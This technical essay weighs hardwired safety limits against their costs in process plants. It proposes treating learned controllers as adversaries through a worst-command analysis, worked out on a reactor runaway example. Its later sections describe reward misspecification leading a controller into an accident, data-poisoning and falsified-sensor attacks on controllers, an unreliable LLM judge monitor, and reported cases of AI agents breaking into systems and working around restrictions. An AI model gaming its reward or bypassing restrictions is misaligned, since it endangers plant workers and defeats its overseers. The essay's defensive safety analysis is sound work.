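A spring-loaded valve rarely shuts a plant down by mistake, but a hardwired relay can, for instance when a wire breaks. If either the safety instrumented system (SIS) or a relay can stop the plant, their false-trip rates add up, so two systems that each trip falsely once in 20 years cause a needless shutdown about once every 10 years.

Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh (2021), in *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt to Achieve Improvements*, calculate what false trips cost a generic oil plant that produces 5,000 barrels a day. A faulty level sensor shuts the plant down once in ten years, and shutting down, deciding to restart and restarting take about three hours. At $60 a barrel, each false trip delays $37,500 of production. The plant can sell that oil later, so they count only 25% or 75% of its value, which gives a cost of $938 or $2,813 a year.

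Their remedy is to add sensors so that it takes two of three to trip the plant. This costs $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, and they recommend it in both the low and high cases. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, part of a software manual, applies a stricter rule, requiring a return above 15% on the average capital invested. If that average is half the purchase price, the extra sensors return about 3% in the low case, which falls short, and 50% in the high case, before the cost of testing and repairs.

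The costs are much higher at a large plant that restarts slowly. With the same oil price and one false trip in ten years, a plant that produces 100,000 barrels a day and takes three days to restart would delay $18 million of production with each trip. Counting a quarter of that value as the cost gives an average of $450,000 a year.

Ansari and colleagues argue that excessive protection loses production without making a plant safer. Esparza and Hochleitner (2010) add that false trips can reduce safety. According to Cenosco's manual, analysts rarely consider safety when they assess false trips, because a false trip puts the process in a safe state. But the plant then has to start up again. Emerson's *Making refinery safety a top priority* reports that refineries spend less than 10% of their time around startups and shutdowns, yet 20% to 30% of process safety incidents happen then. If this vendor's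 figures are right, incidents are at least two to four times as frequent during those periods as during steady running.

More flexible trips can avoid some shutdowns. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a trip at a British refinery that protects a steam system from overheating when the system loses its cooling spray. Engineers simulated a design with two temperature limits. At the lower limit, the trip waits for a set time so that the control system can recover from a mild fault, and at the higher limit it acts without that delay. PTQ reports that this design avoids unnecessary shutdowns without weakening the protection.

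Short delays may be worth a lot across a whole site. In Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas*, the engineer Sharul Rashid values a one-hour delay at $10,000 per loop, or $1 million for 100 loops. Delays don't necessarily require software. Two temperature relays and a hardwired timer could do the refinery's job, but calculating the delay from several changing measurements would be much harder with relays.

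### Retrofits and testing

Adding a relief valve to an existing vessel usually means emptying it first. Stopping the 5,000-barrel plant for two days would delay $600,000 of production. Counting a quarter of that as a cost and spreading it over ten years gives $15,000 a year. An owner who waits for a planned maintenance shutdown avoids most of this cost, but the vessel stays unprotected until then.

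The pipework can be expensive too. A relief valve set to open at 10 bar might close when the pressure at its inlet falls to 9.3 bar. If gas loses 1 bar flowing through a narrow inlet pipe, the valve closes while the vessel is still at 10.3 bar. The flow stops, the full pressure reaches the valve, and it opens again. This rapid cycling can wreck the valve, so design guides recommend losing no more than 3% of the set pressure in the inlet pipe, or 0.3 bar here. If the flare that burns the released gas has no spare capacity, the owner may also have to enlarge it.

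Physical limits cost less to include in the original design than to add later. Rebori-Carretero and colleagues cite research on software security that found a 21% return on measures added during development and 12% on those added during testing. These figures don't transfer directly to valves and relays, but an engineer can move a pipe on a drawing for almost nothing.

Testing also takes production time if the device can't be isolated while the plant runs. AIChE's *Trip & Throttle Valve Reliability* says ethylene plants have very few opportunities to test or maintain the valves that cut off steam to their turbines. Programmable protection has the same problem, because it closes the same valves. An owner can install two relief valves side by side, so that one protects the vessel while technicians remove the other.

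### Limits that do not adapt

A hardwired limit stays the same when a refinery switches to a different crude oil or the weather changes. Suppose a relay trips a reactor at 600°C, and with a new feedstock the reactor runs best at 590°C, with swings of 15 degrees. The relay would trip the reactor repeatedly, even if 620°C would be safe with that feedstock. A locked switch on the relay panel could provide two approved limits, but someone would have to turn it each time the limit needed to change.

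Relief valves are harder to adjust. Mathias points out that gas takes up more volume at a lower pressure, so a valve that was big enough at 10 bar may be too small if the owner lowers its setting to 7 bar. An engineer has to recalculate the valve's capacity and check that the spring can work at the new pressure.

Hardwiring can also take away remote control. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Enterprise Risk Management* (Ohrt, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional water company that serves 500,000 people. It plans a relay at each well so that nobody can switch the chemical dosing pumps on or off through the central control system. That blocks an attacker, but operators then have to drive to the well. If 30 wells each needed two extra visits a month at $150 a visit, the company would spend $108,000 a year.

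The same company's experience shows why physical protection needs skilled staff. When a deep well pump stops, water running back down the pipe can spin it backwards, and restarting it too soon can shear the impeller off its shaft. The older wells had hardwired timers to prevent this, but engineers had used software timers at several newer ones. Staff discovered the difference only in a review, because the records were out of date and people who knew the equipment had retired. The company then fitted hardwired timers at the newer wells too.

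Some physical replacements waste energy. Lampe and Gold suggest that an engineer worried about a motor's variable-speed drive could consider a simple starter, which runs the motor at full speed. An ideal pump's power use falls with the cube of its speed, so it needs about half the power at 80% speed. For a 100-kilowatt pump that runs all year at 80% speed, giving up the drive could cost up to $43,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A hardwired cut-off that acts only above a safe speed would keep most of the savings. Owners should therefore generally look for a device that limits the software before considering one that replaces it.

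### The break-even

An owner can compare all these costs with the expected loss that the device prevents. Let $C$ be the device's yearly cost, including lost output, and $L$ the loss if nothing stops the accident. Let $q$ be the chance in a given year that every other protection fails and the plant needs this device. The device works with probability $1 - \text{PFD}$, so it pays for itself when

$$q \times L \times (1 - \text{PFD}) > C$$

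With a yearly cost of $250,000, a loss of $100 million and a PFD of 0.01, the break-even chance is

$$q = \frac{250{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.99} \approx 0.25\%$$

or about once in 400 years. The loss is plausible for a serious accident. Emerson's *In safe hands* puts the average cost of a major incident caused by operator error at over $80 million, and repairs after the Salem turbine accident cost at least $100 million.

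| Yearly cost of the device | Break-even if the loss is $10 million | Break-even if the loss is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Once in about 200 years | Once in about 2,000 years |
| $250,000 | Once in about 40 years | Once in about 400 years |
| $1 million | Once in about 10 years | Once in about 100 years |

The device's reliability has little effect on the break-even chance. Increasing the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the break-even chance only from 0.25% to 0.28%, whereas halving the yearly cost halves it.

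Accidents alone may not justify an expensive device. With the failure rates assumed earlier, the example vessel needs its relief valve about once every 10,000 years. At that rate, preventing a $100 million loss is worth about $9,900 a year, which might pay for a simple valve but not for a $250,000 device. To justify the expensive device, the owner would have to expect, about once every 410 years, an attack that defeats all the other layers.

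Nobody can measure that rate well, and analysts disagree about whether to estimate it at all. Ohrt and colleagues recommend a similar test, the benefit-cost ratio, but their fictional company treats an attack as certain and so equates risk with consequence. That assumption is reasonable for ranking dangers, but in the break-even formula a certain attack every year would justify spending $99 million a year on one device. An owner can avoid choosing a single probability by first calculating the break-even rate and then judging whether attacks on this plant are likely to be more or less frequent.

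The formula also omits deaths unless the owner includes them in $L$. Ansari and colleagues note that British practice generally accepts safety measures that cost up to ten times their calculated benefit when lives are at risk. Applying the full factor of ten would lower the break-even frequency for the $250,000 device to about once in 4,000 years.

### What the lost efficiency could buy

Engineers who want to optimize a plant can argue that lost efficiency also harms people. If a physical limit makes a plant burn an extra $250,000 worth of natural gas a year, at $5 per million British thermal units, that gas releases about 2,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same money could pay for inspectors, training or repairs that prevent the more common kinds of accident.

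The fuel and emissions are real costs and belong in $C$. The claim about other safety work depends on how the owner uses the savings. There seems to be no published case of a company removing a physical limit, spending the savings on other protection and showing that the plant became safer. An owner who makes this argument should therefore commit the money to a named safety project before removing the limit.

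### Physical limits as a licence for more autonomy

Supporters of physical limits can reply that these limits may let a plant run more efficiently. An owner who isn't sure what a learned controller will do has to keep it in a narrow range. If a valve or relay rules out the worst outcome, the owner might widen that range or let the controller run with less supervision, and an insurer might accept the change. If the extra freedom earns $G$ a year, the break-even chance becomes

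$$q = \frac{C - G}{L(1 - \text{PFD})}$$

With $G$ at $150,000, the $250,000 device breaks even at about one attack in 1,000 years instead of one in 400. If $G$ exceeds $C$, the device pays for itself even if nobody attacks.

A wider operating range may also lead to more demands on the physical device, which is the last line of protection. With a PFD of 0.01 and a loss of $100 million, each extra demand has an expected cost of $1 million. One extra demand every 20 years would cost an average of $50,000 a year, canceling a third of the gain. The owner should therefore keep the software limits and trips that act before the device.

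The evidence for this argument is thin. The Yokkaichi staff's trust in their plant's safety instrumentation suggests that a separate backstop makes people more willing to use a learned controller, but it doesn't show that the backstop has to be non-programmable. Lampe and Gold propose that organisations count engineered controls when deciding whether to authorise a system to operate, and consider this a sign of maturity. They don't report a case of an owner giving a learned controller more authority as a result.

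Insurers could charge less for plants with physical limits. A nuclear insurer already gives credit for some backup overspeed trips, so the idea is realistic. But Rebori-Carretero and colleagues cite research that found no rigorous framework for calculating the benefit of common cyber protections. They also note that insurers' data mostly cover frequent kinds of attack and are hard for outsiders to get.

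### Data that would settle the cost

Plant computers already contain much of the missing evidence. Many optimizing programs can calculate how much more the plant would earn if a limit moved slightly. If owners recorded that value every hour, and which limit was constraining the plant, they would know how much each relief valve or relay reduces output. A year of records might show that most physical limits have no effect on output and that a few account for nearly all the loss.

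Companies could also publish how many false trips hardwired and programmable devices caused, how many hours each restart took, and any incidents during the restart. For retrofits, they would need to separate the price of the equipment from the cost of stopping the plant.

The claim about autonomy should be tested directly. A company with 20 similar plants could fit physical limits at ten of them, chosen at random, during planned shutdowns. Its engineers and insurer would then decide how much freedom to give the learned controller at each plant. After two years, the company could compare output, energy use, insurance premiums and how often the protection had to act. If the ten plants with physical limits had earned more, the company would have a reason to keep the devices regardless of how likely an attack was.

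## Should the learned controller be treated as the adversary?

Before an owner gives a learned controller more freedom, someone has to decide how badly it might behave. One approach is to treat it as the attacker in consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It already has some of the access, process knowledge and resources that Freeman and colleagues assume the attacker has. Its owner gives it write access, it learns in training how the plant responds to commands, and it can act every few minutes for years. An analyst could therefore assume that it may issue any command available to it, in any order.

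A learned controller only partly matches the attacker assumed in CCE. That attacker has every password on the site, while a policy that chooses two setpoints can write only those two numbers. The policy also has no intent to cause harm. Treating it as the adversary is an assumption about which commands could reach the plant, not about how often bad ones will.

No published CCE exercise seems to have treated a learned policy as the adversary, so the procedure below is an inference from CCE and control theory. The closest published proposal is *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* by Koelemij (2026), a process automation consultant. It contrasts AI safety, which tries to make a model trustworthy, with process safety, which aims to keep the process safe even when the model is not. Koelemij argues that the risk comes more from what an AI system has authority to change than from how capable it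 is, and would keep trip settings and shutdown logic outside that authority. The essay gives principles but no way to calculate what a particular policy could do.

### The worst-command procedure

An engineering team could do that calculation in five steps:

1. List every valve, motor and setpoint that the policy can write, with the full range that the receiving equipment will accept.
2. Allow any sequence of commands within those ranges.
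3. Find the worst state that the plant could reach.
4. Count only the safeguards that the policy cannot change.
5. If the worst state is still unacceptable, take away some of the policy's authority or add a protective device.

The result of a worst-command analysis does not depend on how the developers trained the policy. CISA and its partners warn that AI models can become less accurate as a plant changes, and developers often retrain them. The analysis stays valid if the policy loses accuracy or is retrained, as long as the policy's authority and the plant's physics stay the same.

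Control theorists call the states in the third step the reachable set. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, show how to bound it for a plant that follows the linear equation

$$x_{k+1} = Fx_k + Gu_k$$

Here $x_k$ lists the plant's measurements at step $k$, as deviations from normal, and $u_k$ lists the commands, each with a fixed maximum size. The matrices $F$ and $G$ describe how the plant responds. Kafash and colleagues were studying attacks by hackers, but the mathematics is the same whoever sends the commands.

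Finding the exact reachable set is usually intractable, so the method calculates an ellipsoid that encloses it. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous state, no permitted sequence of commands can reach one. If it does, a second calculation tightens the limits on the actuators while preserving as much of their range as possible. In an example with two actuators, this cut the range of one by about 3% and the other by 28%.

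The method falls short for unstable plants. In such a plant, a small deviation grows by itself, so the reachable set is unbounded however tight the limits are. A reactor that produces its own heat can be unstable in this way, and its owner may need more than tighter limits.

### A reactor that can store up heat

Suppose that a feed chemical reacts with a batch of liquid and gives off heat. (The numbers are invented.) The policy sets the feed rate, up to 20 kg a minute, and the position of the cooling valve. The feed tank holds 1,000 kg. Each kilogram of feed releases 1.5 megajoules when it reacts, and the batch needs 10 megajoules to warm by 1°C. If cooling stops while the batch is at temperature $T$ and contains $m$ kg of unreacted feed, it will heat up to

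$$T_{\text{final}} = T + 0.15m$$

The batch normally runs at 80°C with 10 kg of feed entering each minute. The feed reacts quickly at that temperature, so only about 50 kg is unreacted at any moment. If the cooling failed and the feed stopped, the batch would reach 87.5°C. Above 130°C it would decompose and produce gas faster than the relief valve could vent it.

The reaction rate doubles with every 10°C rise, so the reaction is 64 times slower at 20°C than at 80°C. Suppose the policy cools the batch to 20°C, closes the cooling valve and then feeds at the full rate for 50 minutes. When the feed tank is empty, the batch is still only about 40°C and contains roughly 860 kg of unreacted feed. No high-temperature alarm has sounded, because the batch is much colder than usual.

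The reaction then heats the batch, which speeds up the reaction. About ten minutes later the batch passes 100°C, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips and stops the feed, but all the feed is already in the reactor. The batch passes 130°C less than 20 seconds later, and this reaction alone would heat it to about 170°C.

| Protection | A bad sequence of permitted commands | Final temperature |
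|---|---|---|
| None | Stop cooling at 80°C and add all the feed | 230°C |
| Trip that stops the feed at 100°C | Cool to 20°C, stop cooling and add all the feed | 170°C |
| The same trip, plus an interlock that blocks feed below 70°C | Feed at the full rate at 70°C, then stop cooling | About 115°C |
| Feed tank that holds only 300 kg, refilled by hand | Stop cooling at 80°C and add all the feed | 125°C |

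The trip and the interlock must be used together, because the policy can build up feed in a cold batch without the interlock and keep feeding a hot one without the trip. The small tank requires neither, but staff would have to refill it three times per batch, checking each time that the previous charge had reacted and that the batch had cooled to 80°C.

Engineers could also give the learned controller less authority. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), learning adjusts only the parameters of a chemical plant's operating recipe and of the simple controllers beneath it. For this reactor, a fixed recipe could heat the batch before any feed enters and let the policy adjust the feed rate afterwards. The recipe would have to run where the policy could not rewrite it.

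Late trips are a wider problem. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, found that commands within a plant's configured limits can use up the margin operators need to recover, so staff who respond correctly to the alarm still act too late. Engineers at a real fertiliser plant confirmed one weakness of this kind.

### Where bad commands could come from

The source of a bad command affects which safeguards will work. An SIS that the policy cannot write to protects well against a badly trained policy, but it may not protect at all against an intruder who has altered the policy and can also reach the SIS. An owner worried about intruders would therefore build the reactor's trip and interlock from relays.

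An intruder could tamper with a policy before anyone installs it. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes an attacker who alters the recorded measurements an engineer uses to design a controller, so that the engineer unknowingly designs an unstable one. The attacker needs the recorded data but not the plant's true equations. The analysis covers simple linear controllers, but developers of learned controllers also depend on recorded data. An attacker who steals a finished policy can rehearse attacks on it.

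Falsified sensor readings can mislead a policy that nobody has altered. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that false observations caused safety violations in controllers trained to be safe, including one on a physical robot. The attackers did not need to know the controller's inner workings because they could learn enough by watching its normal behaviour. False messages can also mislead language models. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that attackers made teams of language models in a simulated nuclear control room lose a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions.

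A badly specified reward can lead a learned controller to cause an accident without any attacker. Suppose the reactor's developers reward fast feeding and low coolant use, and end each training run when the feed tank is empty. Feeding a cold batch would then score very well. The runaway comes ten minutes after the run ends, so the policy would never be penalized for it. The developers could fix this by running the simulation for another hour, but only if they had thought of the problem.

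An AI system may also bypass restrictions while pursuing a task. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into another company's platform, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had worked around restrictions on real websites. These were general-purpose agents rather than plant controllers, and a small policy that outputs two valve positions could not do anything similar. For a language-model agent with software tools, though, the first step of the procedure should cover everything the agent's computer can reach, including systems the designers never meant the agent to use.

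### Experiments with language-model supervisors

In some of the most detailed recent experiments, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026, *OperAItor*) put language models in charge of the setpoints in a simulated plant. The plant had a reactor, a distillation column, eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent interlocks. The models could change setpoints and production rates, start spare pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but they could not alter or bypass the interlocks. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios with four models and five ways of checking the models' commands. With an earlier series using one of the models, this made 500 runs.

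With no model in charge, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In the main series, three of the models each reduced this to seven, even when the software checked only that each command was permitted. The smallest model reduced it to 13. On balance, the models did much more good than harm.

One run shows that a permitted command can be harmful. A drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking, and the model lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, which made the control system draw off liquid faster. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 when no model intervened. The new setpoint was within its allowed range, but Vyas and Mercangöz point out that such ranges do not guarantee safe operation.

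Adding a second language-model call to judge each command was an unreliable safeguard. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 15 scenarios with the judge and 13 without it. A version with fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced the stops to seven, though it also changed how the model planned its actions. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once and paused the simulated plant while the models worked, which would not be possible with a real plant. The comparison between checking methods is therefore rough. The evidence that a model with ordinary permissions can bring a trip forward is much clearer, because one example is enough to show it.

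### When the trip becomes routine control

A policy that earns more by running close to a limit can make its plant depend on the trip. As before, harm is demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

| Demands a year | PFD | Harm a year | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Once in 1,000 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Once in 100 years |

The trip is as reliable as before, but the accident is ten times as frequent. The lower demand rate is close to the minimum that IEC lets an analyst assume for failures of an ordinary control system. An owner has no good reason to assume an even lower rate for a learned controller.

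Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD overstates the accident rate when demands are very frequent. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 and a yearly test develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years. At 12 demands a year, the multiplication gives 0.12 accidents a year, but accidents from a failed trip can't happen more often than the trip fails, which is about 0.02 times a year.

Training can encourage this dependence. In many simulations the trip always works, so the policy learns that passing a limit only loses some production. OperAItor's economic score, for example, deducts $20,000 for each plant stop, which is a fiftieth of the $1 million expected cost per demand in the earlier example of a $100 million accident. A policy trained on the smaller figure would allow a trip each year for $30,000 of extra output. Developers can correct this by adding the expected accident cost to the penalty for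 a trip.

There is also evidence that AI supervision can reduce demands on the protection system. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) tested reasoning models on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs under ordinary control loops, but never tripped with a version of Claude supervising. The model could not command valves directly, and software tested many of its proposals in a simulation before accepting them.

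Alhazmi's result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about how a policy rewarded for operating near a limit would behave. The model was not trained on the plant's profits, and it kept further from the pressure limit than the expert-designed controller did, partly by feeding about 19% less of one reactant. The expert controller and a fixed table of rules also avoided every trip. The table used the same permitted actions and checks as the model, which suggests that those restrictions explain much of the model's success.

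An owner can watch for rising demand by counting the trips each year. If a plant normally needs its trip once in ten years, two or more trips in the same year would happen by chance in only about one year in 200. A second trip within a year would therefore be a good reason to return the policy to giving advice until engineers find the cause. This check is slow, however, because a plant whose true rate had risen to one trip a year would have two or more trips in only about 26% of years.

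### Is the assumption too pessimistic?

A well-trained policy with accurate sensors probably would not chill a reactor, fill it with feed and turn off the cooling, but ordinary testing can miss a sequence that an attacker would find. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program to crash three simple simulated systems by blocking as few control signals as possible. The trained attacker crashed one conventional controller, for a pendulum, in every run. The same controller would have looked almost safe in a test that blocked signals at regular intervals, which failed to crash it in 97% of runs.

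The trained attacker also crashed every other controller in the experiment, both learned and conventional, which is evidence against treating learned controllers as uniquely fragile. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) treats false data as a danger to chemical process control in general. A conventional controller with the same write access needs the same worst-command analysis if an attacker could take it over. Even on an isolated network, a learned controller needs that analysis because engineers can't read its rule and predict what it will do in an unfamiliar state.

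Treating the policy as the adversary duplicates a completed CCE for any event that a physical device now prevents, since the policy's commands are a subset of what the CCE attacker could send. But CCE also allows owners to rely on detecting an intruder, and a tripwire for stolen passwords would not detect a policy that uses its own valid account. CCE also omits accidents too small to threaten the organisation, such as a fire that kills one worker.

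Assuming the worst of the controller wastes money if it leads the owner to install devices that nobody needs. In a commercial building, the worst sequence of cooling commands may only make some offices hot, and the procedure can stop there. Where deaths are possible, the owner can often remove some of the controller's authority without losing much. For example, blocking feed to a cold reactor loses nothing if operators never had a reason to feed it while cold.

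### Narrow authority

Most learned controllers can change only a few settings within small ranges, but a team still has to look at the whole plant before concluding that this authority is harmless. The reactor's policy had only two outputs, and both stayed in range throughout the runaway. Having fewer settings does make the analysis quicker, and a team could probably analyse a policy with two well-limited setpoints in an afternoon.

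A learned controller's authority can also grow, and Koelemij expects owners to give more of it to systems that keep outperforming people. An owner could require engineers to review every addition to the first step's list as a change to the plant before it takes effect. Otherwise, a series of small software updates could turn a policy that trims a setpoint into one that runs the reactor.

### Can anyone calculate the worst case?

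It soon becomes impossible to search every sequence. If each of two actuators can take three positions, and the policy acts every five minutes for an hour, there are $3^{24}$ sequences, or about 280 billion. With ten actuators there are $3^{120}$, which has 58 digits. Abbas and colleagues also found exhaustive search impractical and used a language model to suggest sequences worth testing. Lampe and Gold note that the analysis gets harder as engineers include more control loops, because the loops affect one another.

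Engineers can avoid much of the search by starting from the accident. Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani (2023), in *Process hazard and operability analysis of BPCS and SIS malicious manipulations*, developed a method for finding which parts of the control and safety systems an attacker would have to manipulate to cause a given event. For a learned policy, the team would check whether it can write to those parts, and would remove from the list any event that requires a part it cannot write to.

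Physical totals can also be used to set a bound without checking each sequence of commands. The calculation for the 300 kg tank used the heat in the feed and the starting temperature, so its answer holds for every order of commands. A pump's maximum flow or a tank's volume can often provide a similar bound. These bounds may be too cautious because they leave out heat that escapes and feed that reacts early.

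Some plants will have no simple total that settles the question, but designers may still be able to restrict the commands themselves. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) calculates the states that an attacker could reach with any bounded commands, and filters the commands to keep those states safe. Like the safety filters described earlier, this one needs an accurate model and code that the policy can't change.

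A team can also estimate the worst case from below by training a second policy in simulation, with the same authority as the real one but a reward for causing damage. Any accident this policy finds is a real weakness in the simulated design. If it finds none, a damaging sequence may still exist. In the reactor with the trip and interlock, an attacking policy that reached 112°C would leave little doubt about the calculated worst case of about 115°C. If the best available bound were 200°C instead, the team would not know whether the reactor could pass 130°C, and the owner would have to choose between more analysis and another device.
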